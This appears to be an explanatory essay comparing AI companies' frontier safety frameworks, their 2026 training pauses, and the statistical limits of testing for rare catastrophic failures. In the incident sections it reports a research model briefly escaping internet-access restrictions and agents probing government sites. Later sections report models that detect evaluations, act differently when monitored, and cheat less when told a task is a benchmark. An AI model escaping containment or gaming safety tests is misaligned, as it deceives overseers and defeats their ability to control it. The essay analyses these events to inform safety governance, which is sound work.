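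The security that one AI company thinks the industry needs can be far from what another has committed to. RAND, an American research institute, rates protection against the theft of model weights on a five-level scale. For new weapons and automated research, Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need about level 4, which should stop most operations by the most capable states. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind has committed to "2+", according to a summary titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This is RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

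Anthropic's reason for the split is that no company controls the total risk from AI. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of the February 2026 version that introduced this approach, concludes that admitting such limits is better than retaining commitments nobody would follow. It also raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

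Both points are reasonable. The drawback is that Anthropic can now proceed without making the "strong argument" in most circumstances, even though it is the most demanding part of the policy.

### Risk Reports and tolerated risk

Many of Anthropic's commitments concern the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. Each report describes the threats, the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards and the remaining risk. The analysis ends with a "risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic explains whether and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model.

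The determination resembles the FDA's weighing of a drug's harms against its benefits, but the patient who risks a drug's side effects is usually also the one who hopes to benefit. Anthropic weighs benefits to the world as a whole, so a model could pass and still fail Fischhoff's stricter test, which requires that the benefits outweigh the risks for everyone.

None of the three companies gives a figure for the risk it tolerates. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no limit on its probability. Google DeepMind requires an "acceptable" level of risk and notes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

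AI companies have a good reason not to set a numerical target: they have no trusted examples like the buildings from which engineers took their reliability targets, so a number might look more precise than it is. But without a target, two people can read the same evidence, reach opposite decisions and both be following the policy. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments.

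### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the safety policy, approve each Risk Report and the plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only when a comparison with other companies' models is a major factor in the decision.

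Anthropic must also get an outside review if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust approves their selection. They see nearly everything and publish their comments, normally within 30 days. But they receive the report only after the chief executive has approved it, around the time it goes to the board and the trust, and they can't block the decision.

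OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

Google DeepMind also makes these decisions internally. Under its framework, "the appropriate governance function" can, for example, let a small group of trusted testers use a model before the full assessment.

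All three companies therefore both measure the risk and decide how much of it to accept, the two roles that Starr wanted to separate.

### Training and internal use

Of the three companies, only OpenAI has a clear rule for stopping training. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework did not specify any. It gave examples of safeguards only for the High level, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model went beyond that level. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

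Since August 2026 OpenAI has also required monitoring during part of the training of its most capable models. Constantin reports that this part is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. Software checks the model's internal activity at every fragment of text and should raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed.

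The companies treat internal deployment less strictly than release:

- **OpenAI** assesses AI agents that only its staff use if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. A model at the High level for cyberattacks needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.
- **Google DeepMind** requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. At its critical levels for AI research, it also requires safeguards for "high-risk" internal use, but not for further development.
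- **Anthropic** must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models did.

Anthropic's 30-day rule requires disclosure but can't prevent a model's use, because the 30 days begin when the model is already in use. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant development and deployment decisions. Later Risk Reports must also include a review of decisions to use the riskiest models internally, but a misaligned model could cause harm before that review.

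Google DeepMind has some reason to treat misuse differently from other dangers. Outsiders can't ask a model for help with a weapon if only employees can use it, but a model that does AI research could cause harm from inside the company. The exemption for misuse makes sense only if employees are trustworthy and nobody steals the weights, so it depends on the company's security rules.

### How competitors can loosen the rule

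All three policies let a competitor's conduct affect how much risk a company accepts. The argument is based on marginal risk. If a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere, restricting one more model may greatly burden its users without protecting anyone.

Two companies are enough to show the weakness of this argument. Suppose each sells a model that could guide a terrorist through making the same weapon. If either company withdrew its model, the terrorist would use the other's. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its own model adds almost nothing to the risk, even though the risk would disappear if both withdrew their models.

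OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but that limit depends on the safeguards of a careless rival. OpenAI's advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models in their ordinary reviews, where these three conditions do not apply.

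Anthropic allows arguments based on marginal risk only with extra requirements. If the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also admit when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and trust must also approve.

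Google DeepMind sets the fewest conditions. When it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if this matches what others apply to similar models.

The argument is stronger for misuse than for misalignment. A terrorist can switch to another company's model, but a misaligned model that sabotages the company that built it does just as much harm whether or not similar models exist elsewhere. Google DeepMind's rules partly reflect this difference. They mention other companies' models when discussing safeguards against misuse, but not safeguards for automated research and misalignment.

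Competitors also determine when Anthropic has promised to delay. It has made two such commitments, both for models past its automated research threshold:

1. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment ends if it loses its lead.
2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

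This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic writes that such a race looks likely enough to prepare for, and the pressure to cut corners would probably be greatest there. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it hasn't promised to.

### The three policies side by side

| Part of the rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
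| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Capability thresholds, regular Risk Reports and major releases | High and Critical thresholds in three areas | Tracked and critical levels, with tests before a new model's first release |
| What someone must show | The risks, and whether the benefits justify them | That safeguards sufficiently minimise severe harm | That the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety case at critical levels |
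| Tolerated risk | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Burden of proof | On the company, but it promises to delay only in two situations | On the company once a model crosses a threshold | On the company once a model reaches a level; below that, the risk counts as acceptable |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | The company's own governance function |
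| Reversibility | Later reports review earlier decisions | Staff recheck safeguards that seem to be failing | Monitoring after release, and new assessments of much stronger versions |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties, says the company has sometimes treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out. This puts more of the burden of proof on OpenAI and makes it less likely to miss a crossing than if it waited for proof.

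The policies give the least attention to reversing a release. Drug trials have stopping rules, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names an event that would automatically make it withdraw a released model. OpenAI does record foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk, and these could be the start of a stopping rule.

### How outside researchers scored the policies

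In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve published policies in December 2025 against 65 criteria, which they drew from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A policy that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would have scored 52%. Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying each other, but they would still miss nearly half of the available marks.

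Companies generally failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, which was one of the most common gaps. Most also failed to set capability thresholds for pausing development or to search systematically for unidentified risks.

The scores measure what companies wrote, not how safely they behaved, and a company could have good practices that it never put in its policy. The choice of criteria also assumes that methods from older industries suit AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since published new versions, so their scores are out of date, but their current policies still give no figure for tolerated risk.

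### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. It applies most fully to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

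SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's definition, which starts at thousands of people harmed. But the law's thresholds only determine which risks a company must address. They don't limit how likely such an incident may be.

The law also lets the company choose what goes into its framework. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply, not its *Preparedness Framework*. The two describe the most dangerous cyber capabilities in almost the same words, but only the *Preparedness Framework* contains the order to halt development. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The halt may therefore be a voluntary promise that California can't enforce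 as part of the legal framework. Anthropic also handles its SB 53 duties in a separate document.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits would address the heavy reliance on self-reporting that GovAI criticised in Anthropic's policy. None of the three state laws sets a maximum probability of harm or requires a company to get state approval before training or release.

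The European Union comes closer to making development and release depend on a safety judgment. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and companies can show compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must define in advance which risks they consider acceptable, and leave a safety margin. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by those criteria. They must normally give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on sale, but they don't have to wait for a reply.

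Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can therefore step in when it thinks a company has accepted too much risk. But the company still decides how much risk is acceptable, and it can start selling a model without the Commission's approval.

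## What happened to those policies when decisions came due?

### May 2025: Claude Opus 4

Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under the same baseline safeguards. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. At ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trained a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protected the model's weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required defences against sophisticated non-state attackers.

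Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the rule that applied to Claude Opus 4. The company had to use the higher safety level, ASL-3, if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had made that determination for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not for Opus 4. It therefore released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if more testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

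Under this rule, doubt has the same effect as a positive test. The burden of proof is on the developer, as it is on a walker in Minnesota who has not measured the ice. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. Acting on that doubt makes sense if:

0.1 × harm the safeguards would prevent in a dangerous model > cost of the safeguards

The safeguards are therefore worth having if the harm they would prevent is more than ten times the burden they impose. But the same 10% doubt is much harder to act on if the rule requires halting development rather than adding a filter.

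The burden was manageable for Opus 4, partly because Anthropic had started early. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic began preparing while its newest model was still Sonnet 3.7, which did not need the protection.

The main defence against misuse was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. Anthropic aimed them at "universal jailbreaks", tricks that reliably get long chains of dangerous help out of a model. It did not try to stop people from getting a single well-known fact, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin. It accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions.

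Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. These included a rule that two people must authorise access and a new limit on how fast data could leave the company's secure systems. The limit works because a model's weights are a very large file. If they take up a terabyte and data can leave at only one megabyte per second, a thief would need a million seconds, or more than 11 days, to copy them, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to tighten them.

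The safeguards stayed in place. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had implemented them at reasonable cost and that some other companies had adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons. This doesn't show whether Opus 4 needed them. A rule that requires safeguards when the need for them is uncertain will sometimes require unnecessary ones.

Anthropic dropped another promise from its 2023 policy, to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The critical essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic could still judge that Opus 4 was too weak to need ASL-4, because a company can compare a model with a threshold before designing the safeguards required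 above it. But the original promise was meant to ensure that the rules for the next level existed before anyone needed them.

### February 2026: Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

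Anthropic mainly argued that if one company paused alone, careless competitors would take the lead. It also said it had expected capability thresholds to be clear enough to persuade governments and other developers to act, but they had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

In biology, for example, Anthropic's models were now passing most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, because a model may answer questions well and still be little help to someone working in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out. The results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

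Ambiguity mattered more as the required response became more expensive. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since a declaration could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The company might then give the public a misleading picture of the risk. Any rule has this weakness if the same organisation judges the evidence and pays for the result. Anthropic responded by reducing what a declaration would require, though having someone else judge the evidence would also address the problem.

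Some of the later requirements may also have been impossible to meet. Anthropic cited RAND's view that level 5, the top of its security scale, was not currently achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the later ASLs to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

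Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a blog post. He acknowledged that the biggest change was moving away from an implied commitment to pause. He stressed how much effort even the ASL-3 safeguards had taken, and he did not expect enough regulation to solve the collective action problem.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, or at least of letting people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Strictly speaking, the commitment had always been conditional, because a footnote in the earlier policy let the company lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. In GovAI's assessment, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund accept this but say that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and did not correct it. Other critics dispute Anthropic's account of how weak the old commitment was.

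Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change and later became more positive. They compare three things Anthropic could have done:

- It could have kept the commitment and actually paused, at the cost of falling behind.
- It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot.
- It could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other checks.

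They prefer the last option and value the Risk Reports that came with it, especially because the reports cover models in internal use. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. A report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead will probably attract less scrutiny. An actual pause would also have warned everyone else, and the sacrifice involved would have made the warning believable.

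They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic reasons, the company should have been campaigning harder for regulation. They add that Anthropic could have kept its lead while promising more things that did not depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for its most capable models.

The case for version 3.0 depends on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, which is some evidence for this. But Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer.

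### The threshold for automated research

Version 3.0 also changed the point at which AI research by AI systems counts as dangerous. Before it, Anthropic had two thresholds for this, and it has since revised the wording again:

| Policy | What crosses the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Before February 2026, lower threshold | AI can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
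| Before February 2026, higher threshold | AI dramatically speeds up AI progress |
| Version 3.0 | AI can compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
| Version 3.4 | AI can replace the whole research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason |

The lower threshold disappeared, and the distance between it and its replacement is considerable. Suppose junior researchers' work takes up a fifth of the time a project needs, AI does it instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes 80% as long, so progress speeds up by a factor of:

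1 / 0.8 = 1.25

To double the speed in this way, AI would have to take over half of the work:

1 / 0.5 = 2

A model that fully automated junior researchers' work could therefore cross the old lower threshold and remain well short of the new one.

Anthropic had a reasonable argument for looking at acceleration, because automating junior work might not cause the runaway progress it fears. But Anthropic had promised that, once a model crossed the lower threshold, the company would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 replaced the affirmative case with the industry-wide "strong argument", which Anthropic did not promise to make itself. Anthropic made this change in the same month that it said crossing the lower threshold was increasingly hard to rule out.

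Later revisions tightened the rule in some ways and loosened it in others. Under version 3.4, the threshold is crossed if automation "plausibly" accounts for a large part of a doubling in speed, so Anthropic need not prove the cause before it acts. The July 2026 clarification narrowed the threshold by excluding steady progress.

### August to October 2026: OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's 2025 framework still required the company to halt development at a Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached that threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had also just experienced a serious security incident involving its AI agents.

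OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research systems, try to break into them and extend its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned training run while it trained at a smaller scale, checked its safeguards and looked for more evidence that its models were aligned. Many other tasks involving Astra stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

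Uncertainty was again enough to trigger precautions. OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra because the model might be at the Critical level, before confirming that it was. Under a similar rule in its monitoring, staff who receive a highest-priority alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This was still not a complete halt to development, because smaller training runs and some work on Astra continued. It is hard to judge whether it satisfied the 2025 framework. The order applied only to a model that had reached the Critical level, and in August OpenAI had not yet concluded that its model had. The framework also did not specify what safeguards would allow work to resume. Like Anthropic with ASL-4, OpenAI had put off writing the rules for the next level, and then had to work them out when it already had the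 model.

Anthropic, by contrast, said that month that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September, however, Anthropic had disclosed a temporary pause of its own in some advanced training, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It did so even though it had already dropped its commitment to pause.

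OpenAI paused again in late September, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an internal research model briefly got past the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI's incident report gives this as the reason for the pause, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The trigger was therefore an event rather than a capability threshold.

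OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to need more pauses (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, less than a week after announcing the pause. By then it had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier model training.

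OpenAI's condition for resuming did not name the safeguards or give anyone outside the company a say in whether they were good enough. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. If OpenAI had required outside testers to finish first, they might have found these flaws while training was still stopped. But the flaws don't prove that OpenAI restarted too early, since almost any large computer system has some and the company was by then searching for its own.

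OpenAI reported losses from both pauses. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November it said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", a phrase quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Neither statement gives a figure. OpenAI used the second to argue for shared rules that would keep cautious companies from falling behind, which gave it some reason to emphasise its losses.

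### Autumn 2026: Anthropic's biology judgments

Anthropic made decisions about biology despite the ambiguity it had described in February. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers new weapons of these kinds.

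In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews major AI releases, agreed with the November judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in ability in advance.

He doubts the method itself, and would even if every judgment so far had been right. Developers can notice a gradual rise in capability because each model does somewhat better than the last, which leaves time to prepare safeguards, as Anthropic did before Opus 4. A sudden jump comes without that warning. Quick tests may not detect it if earlier models already pass most of them, and slow tests may finish too late. If a laboratory study takes six months and a company releases a stronger model every three, the results describe a model two generations old.

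It could help here too if Anthropic carried out its plans for the higher threshold, such as extending its safeguards to more uses, before it was sure that a model had crossed it. The likely drawback is that a wider filter would block more of biologists' legitimate questions.

### Learning or pressure

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 rule, which it had defined in detail in advance. It knew how to build most of the safeguards and could build them without stopping work. It rewrote commitments that were vague or might have required it to stop, and by its own account it did so before its models reached the higher levels.

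Some of this was learning, since in 2023 nobody had tried to apply a capability threshold to a real model. The finding that biology tests leave a lot of uncertainty is useful to anyone writing such rules. Anthropic also added checks, such as a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same.

Anthropic had known about the collective action problem from the start, however, and it gave the risk of a careless rival more weight with each rewrite of its policy. The original 2023 policy already allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to any competitor that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 made competitors' conduct part of the ordinary rule. Anthropic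 also named the anti-regulatory political climate as one of its reasons, though that climate added pressure without changing what anyone knew about safety.

The wood industry also pushed hard for taller timber buildings, but it did not have the final vote on the building code. AI companies, by contrast, amend their policies themselves, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from the companies' explanations.

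The pauses of 2026 are better evidence that companies will accept some delay. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Amodei's essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

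In each case, though, the company chose when to stop and the conditions for restarting, and the training pauses whose length is known lasted days or weeks. The work was mostly something engineers know how to do, such as closing gaps in a network or extending a monitoring system. A company that could not show its model was aligned might have to stop without knowing when it could resume. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

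## Can tests or arguments show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough?

A company that wants to keep developing a model can test it, argue from what it knows about the model, or both. This is often enough for everyday faults. Showing that a catastrophic failure is rare enough is much harder, because even a tiny probability matters and tiny probabilities are difficult to establish.

### The limit on testing

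Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. If testers run it n times, and the trials are independent of each other and resemble real use, the probability that none fails is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A high failure rate would make a clean record unlikely. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

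p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean trials, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, which is why a drug trial of that size can easily miss a death rate of one in 10,000. A bound of one in a million requires about three million clean trials. If exactly one of n trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. If engineers then repair the fault, they have a new system and, strictly speaking, have to start the count again.

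A perfectly safe system would give the same bound after the same number of trials. The bound reflects the limit of what testers can know from those trials, so a high bound is not evidence that the system is dangerous.

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

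Repairing faults as they appear makes a program more reliable, but the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it helps less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement from repairs using data from six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

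### What prior knowledge can add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone should believe after watching a program run perfectly. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the program and sees it run for T hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one in two, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. The observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours before the chance of a billion more reached one in two.

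Nobody really starts with no knowledge, and the same mathematics shows how much knowledge would help. In the simplest case, it counts as b extra hours of clean running:

(b + T) / (b + T + t)

Suppose a company wants a 50% chance that its system will run for another million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. Even if the test shows no failures, the company's prior knowledge must be equivalent to 999,000 hours of failure-free testing. The test adds almost nothing, so the company must already believe most of the conclusion before testing begins.

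Littlewood and Strigini looked for something that could justify such a strong belief. One candidate is a good development method, but if all we know about a method is that it has produced ten highly reliable programs in ten attempts, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next won't be as good. Experience with similar products also helps, but engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two programs are. Having separate teams write the same program, so that a faulty version can be outvoted, reduces failures by less than one might expect, because some inputs are hard for everyone and the versions tend to fail on the same ones. AI companies that use one model to monitor another may also have this problem, especially if both models were trained on similar data.

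Structural engineers can learn more from a test because they understand how load relates to failure. A beam that holds 20 tonnes will normally hold 10, and the reliability index quantifies the margin. Software has no comparable measure of stress. Both ordinary programs and frontier models can handle a difficult input and then fail on one that looks easier.

Combining several kinds of evidence gives more assurance than any one alone, but Littlewood and Strigini thought the gain was modest. They did not rule out very reliable software. US telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year for a long time before a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know beforehand that a system will be that reliable.

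Regulators have dealt with this in two ways. Aviation guidelines for software required good development practice but stated no failure rate, because no method could verify one. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice provides far less assurance than aircraft need. Draft British nuclear guidance barred assessors from ever assuming that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free trials could support that figure, and other safety systems must supply the rest of the protection.

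### When trials differ from real use

AI developers can run tests much faster than aircraft engineers can. If a test conversation costs ten cents, three million of them cost $300,000, which a large company can easily afford. But a failure rate of one in a million may still be far too high, because a service with 100 million conversations a day could have 100 failures a day. To show that a catastrophe will happen less than once in 1,000 years, the company would have to simulate about 3,000 years of its traffic.

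The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Three million small variations on 1,000 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 1,000 trials, which can only bound the failure rate at 0.3%. The formula's other assumption is that real users resemble the testers. Attackers search for a request that works and share it, so a failure that almost never occurs in ordinary conversation can become routine for anyone who knows the request.

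Another difficulty is that a model can infer from a prompt that it is being tested and act differently, whereas bridges and drugs behave the same whether or not anyone is measuring them. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several of the properties that make models possible to oversee were weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether someone was monitoring them. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs.

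Suppose, pessimistically, that runs in which a model suspects a test reveal nothing about how it behaves otherwise. Out of three million clean trials, only 4%, or 120,000, would then count. The upper bound would rise from one in a million to:

3 / 120,000 = 1 in 40,000

This is a worst case, since a model may consider whether it is being tested without changing its behavior. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

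In that comparison the tests made the models look less safe than they were. Other evidence suggests that tests can also make models look safer than they are. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while an earlier version's hardly changed. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and its author calls the result very tentative. But a test that errs in either direction breaks the assumption behind 3/n, and testers can't correct the error unless they know its direction and size.

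The ability to notice tests is also spreading. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses test awareness as an issue for its fixed tests, which the company combines with adversarial audits and monitoring of both training and real use. Monitoring real use avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it can only find a failure once the model is in use.

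### A trial with 153 novices

Some tests measure what people can do with a model, and these take much longer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know who had used AI.

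Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For example, 69% succeeded at growing cells with AI and 55% without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

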